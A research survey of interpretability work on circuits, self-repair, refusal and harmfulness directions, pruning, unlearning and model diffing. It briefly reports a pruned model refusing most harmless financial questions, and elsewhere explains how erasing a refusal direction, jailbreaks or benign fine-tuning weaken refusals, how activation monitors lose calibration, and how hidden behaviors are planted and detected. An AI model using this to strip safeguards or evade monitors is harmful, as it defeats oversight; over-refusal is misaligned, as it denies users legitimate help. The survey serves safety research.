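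Tigges and colleagues looked for these steps in the Pythia family, whose developers saved copies of each model throughout training. Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model kept solving the task. The steps themselves were much more stable. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, name-mover heads and heads that suppress repeated words together accounted for more than 70% of the attention heads' direct effect on the answer, and this share changed little once the circuit had formed. The circuits did differ somewhat between model sizes. For example, the smallest model had no heads that specialize in detecting repeated tokens.

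This is good evidence of agreement, but the Pythia models share an architecture and training data, and the tasks were simple. Random seeds may matter less than architecture or training data. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that attend to the previous token appeared at roughly the same point in training in every run of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model.

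Mechanisms are less similar across models from different developers. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's IOI accuracy when Xu removed attention heads selected by which tokens they attend to.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B (90.4% before removal) | OLMo 1B (87.8%) | OLMoE 1B-7B (58.6%) |
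|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Comparing accuracy alone exaggerates the differences between the models. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads barely changed its accuracy, but it cut the average lead of the right name over the wrong one from 3.95 logits to 0.95. Removing Pythia's name-mover heads made it slightly more accurate, which appears to conflict with Tigges and colleagues, but the two studies selected heads differently. Tigges and colleagues required that removing a head hurt performance, in addition to checking its attention pattern. Xu relied on attention patterns alone, which may include heads that attend to the right name but don't cause the model to give it.

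Another reason Xu's results need replication is that GPT-2 small named the right person only 13% of the time in Xu's tests. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7% for the same model, in line with earlier work.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) found that removing a single attention head eliminated at least 80% of IOI performance in Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, while Pythia models required removing two to five heads for the same effect. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen's attention design, in which several heads share some of their computation, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data. The critical head was in layer 23 of the smallest Qwen model and in the first layer of the other two. In those two, removing all the first layer's heads also eliminated more than 90% of the models' accuracy at recalling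 facts. That layer may do general processing that every task needs, in which case the experiment disrupted that processing rather than locating a mechanism for IOI.

Models can do indirect object identification without the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. A 370-million-parameter Mamba model, which is not a transformer and updates a running state as it reads, shifts each name forward by one position and does the key steps in its 39th layer, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer with one layer and two attention heads that solves a fixed form of the task perfectly.

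### Many circuits in one network

Comparing networks' mechanisms assumes that each network has a single mechanism to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that still computed XOR perfectly after the rest of the network was deleted.

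They then asked what each neuron in those circuits might be computing. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which use different intermediate steps. On average, 535.8 logic-gate interpretations fit a circuit's activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing the activations had exactly the effect expected under that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

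Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Nobody can run such a search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over from toy networks, but they want a reason to think it would disappear. They also ask whether it matters, since several explanations can be good enough if they only have to predict and control a model's behavior. This is less reassuring for safety, because explanations that give the same predictions on every tested input may give different ones on an untested input.

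### Backup components

Ablation can also mislead when other components compensate for the removed one. Wang and colleagues found backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when researchers remove the main ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported the same thing for whole layers. After researchers removed one attention layer, another had a larger effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to measure the compensation. If a head directly contributes 0.5 logits to the right answer but removing it lowers that answer's logit by only 0.2, other components have made up the remaining 0.3.

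When removing a component lowers a model's output by less than that component contributed, researchers call the difference self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggests that the compensating components were already pushing against the main one, which is a simpler explanation than the model responding to the damage. Suppose a main component adds 3 logits to the right answer, and a counterweight always subtracts a third of whatever the main component adds, for a total of 2. Removing the main component also removes the counterweight's effect, so the total falls by 2 instead of 3. A researcher would record 1 logit of self-repair, although no component had switched on.

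To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four language models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength λ of these neurons' signal from 1, its normal value, through 0 to −1, which reversed it. If a backup component waits for a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. A counterweight's should follow a straight line:

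contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the main signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. The researchers picked 81 later components for their effect on words about truth and falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights. This is strong evidence against a special repair mechanism in these cases, but it covers only short tasks with one-word answers, and three of the ten IOI heads remain unexplained.

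Some redundancy may still be real. In Xu's Pythia model, removing the name-mover heads raised accuracy by 7 points and removing the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33. If these effects added up, removing both would have lowered accuracy by 26 points. Instead it fell by 53, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one. So if a harmful behavior survives the removal of one component, that component may still have been causing it.

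### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every input. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color, so running it on every pixel draws a picture, in this case a skull. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked and software bred new networks from the ones that had drawn them. The researchers trained the second network from new random weights, using the same architecture and ordinary gradient descent, to reproduce the first network's picture.

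Each hidden neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture. In the Picbreeder network, these pictures become symmetric in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, they are a patchwork, and the left and right sides match only at the output.

Changing a single weight also affects the two networks differently. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, varying a weight distorts the skull and almost always breaks its symmetry. A hidden layer can encode the same function in many ways, so this disorder might depend only on the choice of axes. To test this, Kumar and colleagues also varied the weights in random directions, and only the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways.

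They call the second network's internals a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce such representations, and that in large models these may harm generalization, creativity and the ability to keep learning.

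Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their claim is far from proven. Their position paper's detailed comparisons cover only three Picbreeder images, and their evidence on language models is mostly inconsistent behavior. For example, GPT-3 correctly totaled 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it answered 10 instead of 9 each time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but we can't tell why from its answers alone. Kumar and colleagues say that it might have learned a single procedure for counting, or might still have fractured ones that cover more cases.

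*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues for nearly the opposite tendency. It describes transformers trained on artificial sequences that mix several independent processes. In one setup, representing the processes separately takes 10 dimensions, while representing every combination takes 242, which favors separate representations. Real text rarely divides into such independent parts, and neither line of work has shown which tendency is stronger in a large language model. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up to the skull study, proposes an extra training loss that encourages regular representations, which could allow a more direct test of whether they help.

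### When a different mechanism changes behavior

If two networks agree on every possible input, a difference in mechanism can't affect their outputs until someone changes the weights or activations. This applies to the two skulls and to modular addition, which has only 3,481 pairs of numbers to check. Language models always have new inputs, and different mechanisms can give different outputs on them. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules, each of which works in a limited range, and that they do worse in unfamiliar settings such as base 9. Two models with different collections of rules could get the same ordinary sums right and fail on different unusual ones.

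Further training can change a mechanism without changing behavior, as when Pythia's attention heads exchanged roles. Anyone monitoring the original name-mover head would then have been watching the wrong component. Kumar and colleagues predict that the mechanism also affects how a network behaves under further training. Because training adjusts weights, a network in which most small adjustments break the skull's symmetry should learn a new face less easily. This is plausible, but they varied the weights by hand and did not train the two networks on anything new.

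The clearest evidence comes from damaging the models. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their models' embeddings to three circles, the Clock model still got every sum right, but the Pizza model's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With one circle left, the Pizza model got 32.8% of sums right, and none for certain differences between the two numbers, as expected from its algorithm when the inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The Clock model's errors did not depend on the difference. Here, the researchers could tell from the mechanism which inputs would fail. Compressing a language model is a milder form of damage. If two chatbots refuse the same requests through different mechanisms, compression could make each one stop refusing a different set of requests.

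## When fine-tuning changes behavior, does the representation change too?

Fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's refusals even when nothing in the training data is dangerous. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally declines to explain how to rob a bank, but it starts to lay out a plan after training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers. It still declines if the same amount of training uses math word problems instead.

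If a model refuses less often after fine-tuning, its activations may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or they may still do so without leading to a refusal. A monitor that uses activations to detect harmful requests would stop working only in the first case. A developer can't determine which case applies from the refusal rate alone.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

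In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on one direction in the residual stream. The direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, researchers can erase it from an activation vector h:

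h′ = h − (h·r)r

For example, if r = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), then h′ = (0, 4). Erasing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction separate from this one. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. In a blog post of the same name, they report that removing the template tokens after the request made models refuse harmful requests much less often, even though a model has read the whole request at both positions and could represent the same things at each.

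To separate harmfulness from refusal, one study examined harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. Activations at the request's last token clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the chat template's last token clustered by whether the model refused.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so the researchers needed another test to tell them apart. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". When they steered harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

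The change to "Certainly" is the more informative result, because a direction that only produced refusals would not cause it. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might make that word more likely regardless of what the model represents about harm. When a reader of the blog post questioned whether "No" counted as a refusal, the researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting refusal words.

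*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in GPT-OSS, a newer open-weight model from OpenAI. The cosine similarity between its harmfulness and refusal directions was 0.16, which puts them about 81 degrees apart.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place. Training models to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness signal. The researchers used this signal to build a detector, which correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, correctly classified 17.8% of them.

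### Freezing the probe

Cao and colleagues tested whether harmfulness also remains readable after fine-tuning on ordinary data. They used eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model with LoRA on each of five datasets with three random seeds, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. They also fully fine-tuned two of the models on three of the datasets, which added 18 more.

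They fitted linear probes on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, with one probe for each layer at each of the two token positions. They then applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The test set contained 288 harmful and 288 harmless requests not used to fit the probes. To measure harmful compliance, they used a language model to judge whether each answer gave the harmful help requested. A second judge agreed on 98% of answers.

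Freezing the probes matters because a newly fitted probe can work perfectly where the old one fails, as in the rescaled toy network. A frozen probe tests whether the old readout still works, which a developer needs to know before keeping a monitor after an update.

Cao and colleagues report two main measures of how well a probe works. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But AUROC barely changes when two well-separated groups move closer together. The researchers therefore also measured the distance between the groups:

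d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores

Here the spread is the pooled standard deviation within the two groups. A probe's retention is its d′ in the fine-tuned model divided by its d′ in the original.

Suppose harmful requests originally score 10 on average and harmless ones score 0, with a spread of 1 in each group, so d′ is 10. If fine-tuning lowers the harmful average to 5.3 and raises the spread to 1.3, d′ falls to about 4.1 and retention is 0.41. If the scores follow a bell curve, the old threshold of 5, halfway between the original averages, will now miss about 40% of harmful requests. A new threshold of 2.65 would still separate the groups well, misclassifying only about 2% of each.

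These are the median changes in gap and spread that Cao and colleagues measured at the template's last token in models with weakened refusal.

### Two readings of the same model

Of the 138 fine-tuned models, 84 had weakened refusal, meaning they complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than their original models did. Training on general instructions accounted for most of the weakening. Training on math problems weakened refusal in only one of the original models, OLMo-2-13B.

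The frozen probes worked at the request's last token in every fine-tuned model, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 and retention between 0.97 and 1.13. They worked even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in models with weakened refusal and 0.87 in the others. In the weakened models, the probe's original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token. Harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, but harmless ones had stayed where they were, so the threshold never flagged a harmless request. The probe still reliably ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.981.

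The table shows the ranges for some of the models.

| Model and training method | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance in weakened versions | Retention at request's last token, all versions | Retention at template's last token, weakened versions | Retention at template's last token, other versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.7% | 34–59% | 1.00–1.06 | 0.27–0.34 | 0.89–1.02 |
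| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0.7% | 54–84% | 0.98–1.05 | 0.23–0.26 | No such versions |
| Ministral-8B, LoRA | 24.3% | 46–92% | 1.00–1.07 | 0.44–0.49 | 0.69–0.96 |
| OLMo-2-13B, LoRA | 1.0% | 12–48% | 0.97–1.04 | 0.20–0.45 | 0.46–0.93 |
| Qwen3-32B, LoRA | 2.1% | 13–22% | 1.00–1.02 | 0.57–0.76 | 0.88–0.99 |

Across all 138 models, those with larger increases in harmful compliance tended to retain less separation at the template's last token. The Spearman rank correlation was −0.87, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. At the request's last token, the correlation was only 0.16.

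The same pattern appeared among individual requests. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the requests that weakened models complied with had a median position of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those they refused. At the request's last token, the requests they complied with were still at 0.95.

For example, after Alpaca training, Llama answered a request for tools to scrape email addresses, and the request's position at the template's last token fell from 0.65 to 0.01. The position of a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria also fell, from 0.97 to 0.30, but Llama still declined it. The position therefore reflects a tendency to refuse but doesn't determine whether Llama refuses.

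The representation at the request's last token did change. In models with weakened refusal, a typical activation vector at that token moved by about half the distance between the original averages for harmful and harmless requests. But this movement didn't bring the two groups closer together along the direction the probe uses.

### What survives, and what a monitor could use

Some of the loss at the template's last token comes from a change in how the model represents the information. Cao and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the weakened models and found retention of 0.67 at that token, compared with 0.38 for the frozen probes. The new probes could not recover the rest of the loss.

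Some of the loss also comes from training a model to produce new answers at all. The score of a frozen probe for whether a request was longer than average fell to 0.72 at this token in models that kept refusing, and to 0.58 in models with weakened refusal. The harmfulness probe's score fell further than the length probe's in the models with weakened refusal but less in the others, so it followed refusal much more closely.

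These results are strong evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal without removing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. But Cao and colleagues measured activations without changing them, so they do not claim that the model uses the information the probe detects. The steering results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that the harmfulness direction can affect a model's judgments, but whether it still does after this kind of fine-tuning must be tested separately.

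Timing doesn't establish cause either. In LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template's last token had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps. By then, harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. Retention fell earlier than compliance rose, but the same change elsewhere in the model might have caused both.

A developer could still use the template reading to find which versions of a model have lost the most refusal, without generating any answers. But a given reading doesn't indicate the same level of compliance in every model. Versions of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusal kept 0.57 to 0.76 of the original separation, while five versions of Gemma-3-12B whose compliance had risen by at most 8 points kept 0.42 to 0.50.

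Cao and colleagues also suggest that a monitor calibrated on the original model can keep working after fine-tuning if it reads the request's last token, but this is too optimistic for requests unlike those used to fit the probes. The harmful and harmless requests in the main tests came from different collections, which made them easier to separate. On other collections, median retention in weakened models was 0.84, and the probes were less accurate even before fine-tuning.

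The next table shows what the original models' probes flagged in these other collections at their original thresholds. The table's harmless requests were designed to look harmful.

| Position of probe | New harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Request's last token | 27–51% | 1–6% |
| Template's last token | 97–99% | 47–83% |

A frozen probe at the request's last token could therefore keep nearly all its original separation and still miss half or more of new harmful requests. High retention means only that fine-tuning did little damage to the probe, which may still be too poorly calibrated to be a good monitor.

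Cao and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning in English but not reinforcement learning, and they excluded reasoning models from their claims about behavior. They also tried a reasoning version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, and the harmfulness reading taken at the request again survived fine-tuning. But instruction training made the model almost stop reasoning, so they couldn't fairly compare its answers before and after.

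If fine-tuning can weaken the link between recognizing harm and refusing, one possible defense is to strengthen that link. *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions across the request and the response.

### Recognizing harm without producing it

A model can also lose much of its ability to produce harmful answers while still being able to recognize harm. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, showed this by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. To choose the weights, they calculated a score for each weight W from harmful requests and answers:

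score = W × (slope of the loss with respect to W)

The loss is low when the model assigns the harmful answer a high probability. A negative score means that removing the weight should make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, but kept those that mattered most for ordinary tasks. They removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

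The table shows how pruning affected two models. The researchers supplied the first few words of each answer, because the pruned models otherwise refused nearly every prompt about harm.

| | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-14B before | Qwen2.5-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
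| Harmful requests recognized | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

The pruned models could still recognize most harmful requests and explain the danger, so producing harmful answers depends on some weights that recognizing harmful requests does not. But the two abilities were not fully separate. After pruning, Llama wrongly called almost a third of harmless requests harmful, and it refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%.

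An increase in refusals can't explain the whole drop in harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues also removed weights responsible for refusal and supplied the beginning of a harmful answer. Under this stronger attack, pruning still cut Llama's average harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35.

The weights for refusal and harmful generation were also distributed differently across layers. Pruning refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers had the same effect as pruning them throughout the model. For harmful generation, no range covering a quarter of the layers or less was enough.

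Orgad and colleagues then fine-tuned pruned and unpruned models on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, and measured how harmful the models' answers were without any further attack.

| Model after training on Dolly | Harmfulness without pruning | Harmfulness with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 |

This fits the frozen-probe results. Ordinary instruction data probably make it easier for a model to use an existing ability to produce harmful content, rather than teaching it that ability. This would explain why weakening the ability beforehand helps. But the protection was much weaker in the largest model, where pruning lowered the score by only about a third.

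Training on just 30 harmful examples partly restored harmful generation in the pruned models. Some of the new answers had the format of harmful instructions without the useful details. Asked to design a tool for generating fake business reviews, an unpruned Llama produced a detailed specification, while the pruned version gave only a name and a one-sentence description. An automated grader scored the two answers 0.95 and 0.81, so the scores overstated how much useful ability had returned. Still, 30 examples could not have taught the models everything they produced, so pruning had made some of their knowledge harder to use without erasing it.

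### When forgetting is reversible

Unlearning is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain data, such as private records or dangerous instructions. Developers usually test whether the model can still answer questions about the data it should forget (the forget set) and whether it still performs well on other data (the retain set).

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearned knowledge came back after brief further training. They call forgetting reversible if this relearning almost restores the original performance on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. Ideally, unlearning would be irreversible without being catastrophic.

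After a single unlearning request, the language model Yi-6B became less accurate on the forget set. But the CKA similarity between its activations before and after unlearning stayed close to 1 in every layer, and relearning often restored most of the lost accuracy.

The researchers then applied 100 unlearning requests in succession, using a method that raises the loss on the forget set. Besides CKA, they measured how far each layer's activations had moved within the plane containing the original model's two main directions of variation at that layer. The mean PCA distance is the average of this movement over all layers.

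| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning (78.9% originally) | Forget-set accuracy after relearning | Mean PCA distance before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133.2 |

In all three cases, the model also lost most or all of its accuracy on the retain set. Two of the models later recovered almost completely, so low test scores alone did not show that the knowledge was permanently lost. The activations of those two had moved much less than those of the third. CKA also stayed high when forgetting was reversible, while the irreversibly damaged model had low CKA even after relearning.

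These measurements gave useful warnings before anyone tried to recover the knowledge. However, someone who knew how aggressively the developers had trained each model could have made the same predictions from this table. Xu and colleagues report similar patterns for other models, datasets and unlearning methods, but only for a fixed amount and source of relearning data. They don't give a general threshold between reversible and irreversible forgetting.

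Relearning on the forget set could also teach the facts again from scratch. Rapid recovery makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, and in the main experiments as little as 10% of the forget set restored performance. Relearning on unrelated data is a cleaner test because those data don't contain the answers, but it restored performance more slowly.

Whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered also depends on access to the weights. When unlearning had reversibly ruined a model's general performance, prompts, jailbreaks and in-context examples all failed to bring the knowledge back. An ordinary user might be unable to recover it, even though someone able to fine-tune the model could.

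Xu and colleagues came closest to permanent, targeted forgetting with a method that updates only selected weights. In one experiment, forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after relearning on unrelated data. But retain-set accuracy also fell considerably, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The researchers call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but they did not try relearning on the forget set itself in this experiment.

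### Low similarity doesn't prove deletion

Knowledge can survive unlearning partly because a small change near a model's output can greatly alter its answers while leaving earlier layers almost untouched. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that most of the unlearned models it tested remained highly similar to the originals according to CKA, and that the unlearning methods had mainly changed the final layer. The paper compares unlearned models with models retrained without the forget set, because successful unlearning should make a model's representations more like the retrained model's than the original's.

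Other researchers now score unlearning partly by changes in the representation. *POUR* (2025) combines two quantities: a, the CKA similarity to the original on the retain set, and b, which is 1 minus the CKA similarity on the forget set. The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2ab / (a + b)

If the similarity is 0.95 on both sets, then a is 0.95, b is 0.05, and the score is only about 0.10, even if the model now answers every forget-set question wrongly. The score therefore detects a model whose final layer has changed but whose earlier representations have not.

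But an unlearning method could score high without deleting any knowledge, because rearranging a representation can also lower CKA, as in the rescaled toy network.

*Erase at the Core* (2026), which aims to change a network's inner layers as well as its output, adds a more direct measure. For image classifiers trained to forget 100 of 1,000 classes, it estimates how much information about the forgotten classes remains in the inner layers, compared with a network retrained without those classes. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it requires retraining, which Xu and colleagues note is prohibitively expensive for large language models.

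## Can comparing a model before and after training reveal a hidden behavior?

The studies of refusal and unlearning measured what happened to a known behavior. A developer looking for a hidden behavior, such as a subtle preference for one company's products, doesn't know which behavior to measure. One option, called model diffing, is to compare the model with its version from before the training and look for whatever changed.

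Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning should be easier than understanding one model from scratch, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training and probably changes less. To test whether the comparison works, researchers plant hidden behaviors in models themselves, so they know what it should find. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

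### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a simple method called the Activation Difference Lens. It requires no guess about the hidden behavior:

1. Run both models on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens.
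3. Average these differences over all the samples, which gives one vector per token position.
4. Translate each vector into tokens. One way, the logit lens, applies the model's unembedding to the vector as if it came from the last layer. Another, Patchscope, inserts the vector into the model while it reads a prompt that repeats each word, and records which word it predicts next.
5. Steer the fine-tuned model with each vector while it answers 20 everyday prompts, and see what the answers drift toward.

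The averaging matters because the difference on an input x can be thought of as

δ(x) = b + e(x)

where b is a constant shift and e(x) depends on the text. If the text-dependent parts point in no consistent direction, averaging 10,000 of them shrinks them about a hundredfold and leaves b. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, for example, the average difference translated into words such as "culinary", although the web text had nothing to do with cakes.

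Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, built on 7 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from made-up documents. Others gave harmful advice, hid a secret word, or had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned, and a second language model graded its answer from 1 to 5.

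| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

The differences clearly helped, but the 91% figure uses a lenient standard for success. For a model with false facts, a grade of 2 required identifying only the topic, such as cake baking. An auditor who knew the topic would know where to look but not which claims were false.

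### Why the trace is so easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by favoring cakes in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tried. The loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, as expected if the shift was a harmful side effect, and the result for the third was unclear.

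Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. One ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well when the extra text was added, so some of the lost trace may reflect a weaker behavior. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no readable trace. The method therefore worked best on models fine-tuned only on narrow data, and few developers would train a product that way.

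### One dictionary for two models

Averaging also discards changes that occur only on certain inputs. Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, can preserve these changes. They extend the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each dictionary entry, or latent, corresponds to one concept.

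A crosscoder computes a single strength fⱼ(x) for each latent j and uses it to reconstruct both models' activations. Apart from a constant vector for each model,

base model's activations ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) bⱼ

chat model's activations ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) cⱼ

If cⱼ is long and bⱼ is close to zero, the latent looks like a concept that exists only in the chat model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that many such latents are artifacts of the original crosscoder training method, which penalizes both the reconstruction error and fⱼ(x) times the sum of the lengths of bⱼ and cⱼ.

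One artifact, complete shrinkage, makes a weak concept look absent. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's, and the crosscoder minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of 0.8 times the length of each vector. The best length is then 0.6 for the chat model's vector and exactly 0 for the base model's, because any base vector longer than 0 would increase the penalty more than it reduced the squared error.

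The other artifact, latent decoupling, splits one concept into two latents, one chat-only and one base-only. If the two always switch on together, they incur the same total penalty as a single shared latent, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

To check a latent, they calculated how much of it best explains each model's activations and divided the base model's figure by the chat model's. The ratio is 0.3 in the example above, so the concept exists in both models. They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch. This rule does not penalize length, and duplicate latents take up some of the limited places.

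The original method found 3,176 apparently chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B, but most failed the check. Most of those found with BatchTopK passed, and many were easy to interpret. Some activated on requests for harmful instructions, others on false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings.

Even the corrected crosscoder missed much of the difference between the base and chat models. Minder and colleagues added its chat-model contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. This closed 78% of the gap in output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, over the first nine tokens of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the crosscoder's contributions did, so a hidden behavior could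 easily be in the part it missed.

Dictionary size can also create apparent differences between models. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model with known shared and exclusive features. A pattern that researchers had attributed to model differences appeared there with a small dictionary and vanished with a larger one. Ordinary crosscoders struggle with narrow fine-tuning, so *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a training term that favors directions that change between the models. This version did better than SAE-based methods on 10 model organisms, but only as well as methods that use no dictionary.

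### Do we need the internals at all?

The agent that only sent prompts failed even though it could prompt both models. It had to rely on sampled text, which rarely shows small changes in probability. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a tester will almost never see the word, but its logit has risen by about 4.6 relative to the other tokens.

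*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) used these logits directly. At each position in ordinary text, the method listed the tokens whose logits fine-tuning had raised most, then counted which tokens appeared on the most lists. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens and helped an agent more. This held both when the training data contained no ordinary text and when it contained twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model systematically comparing two models' text alone described their differences about as well as an SAE-based method.

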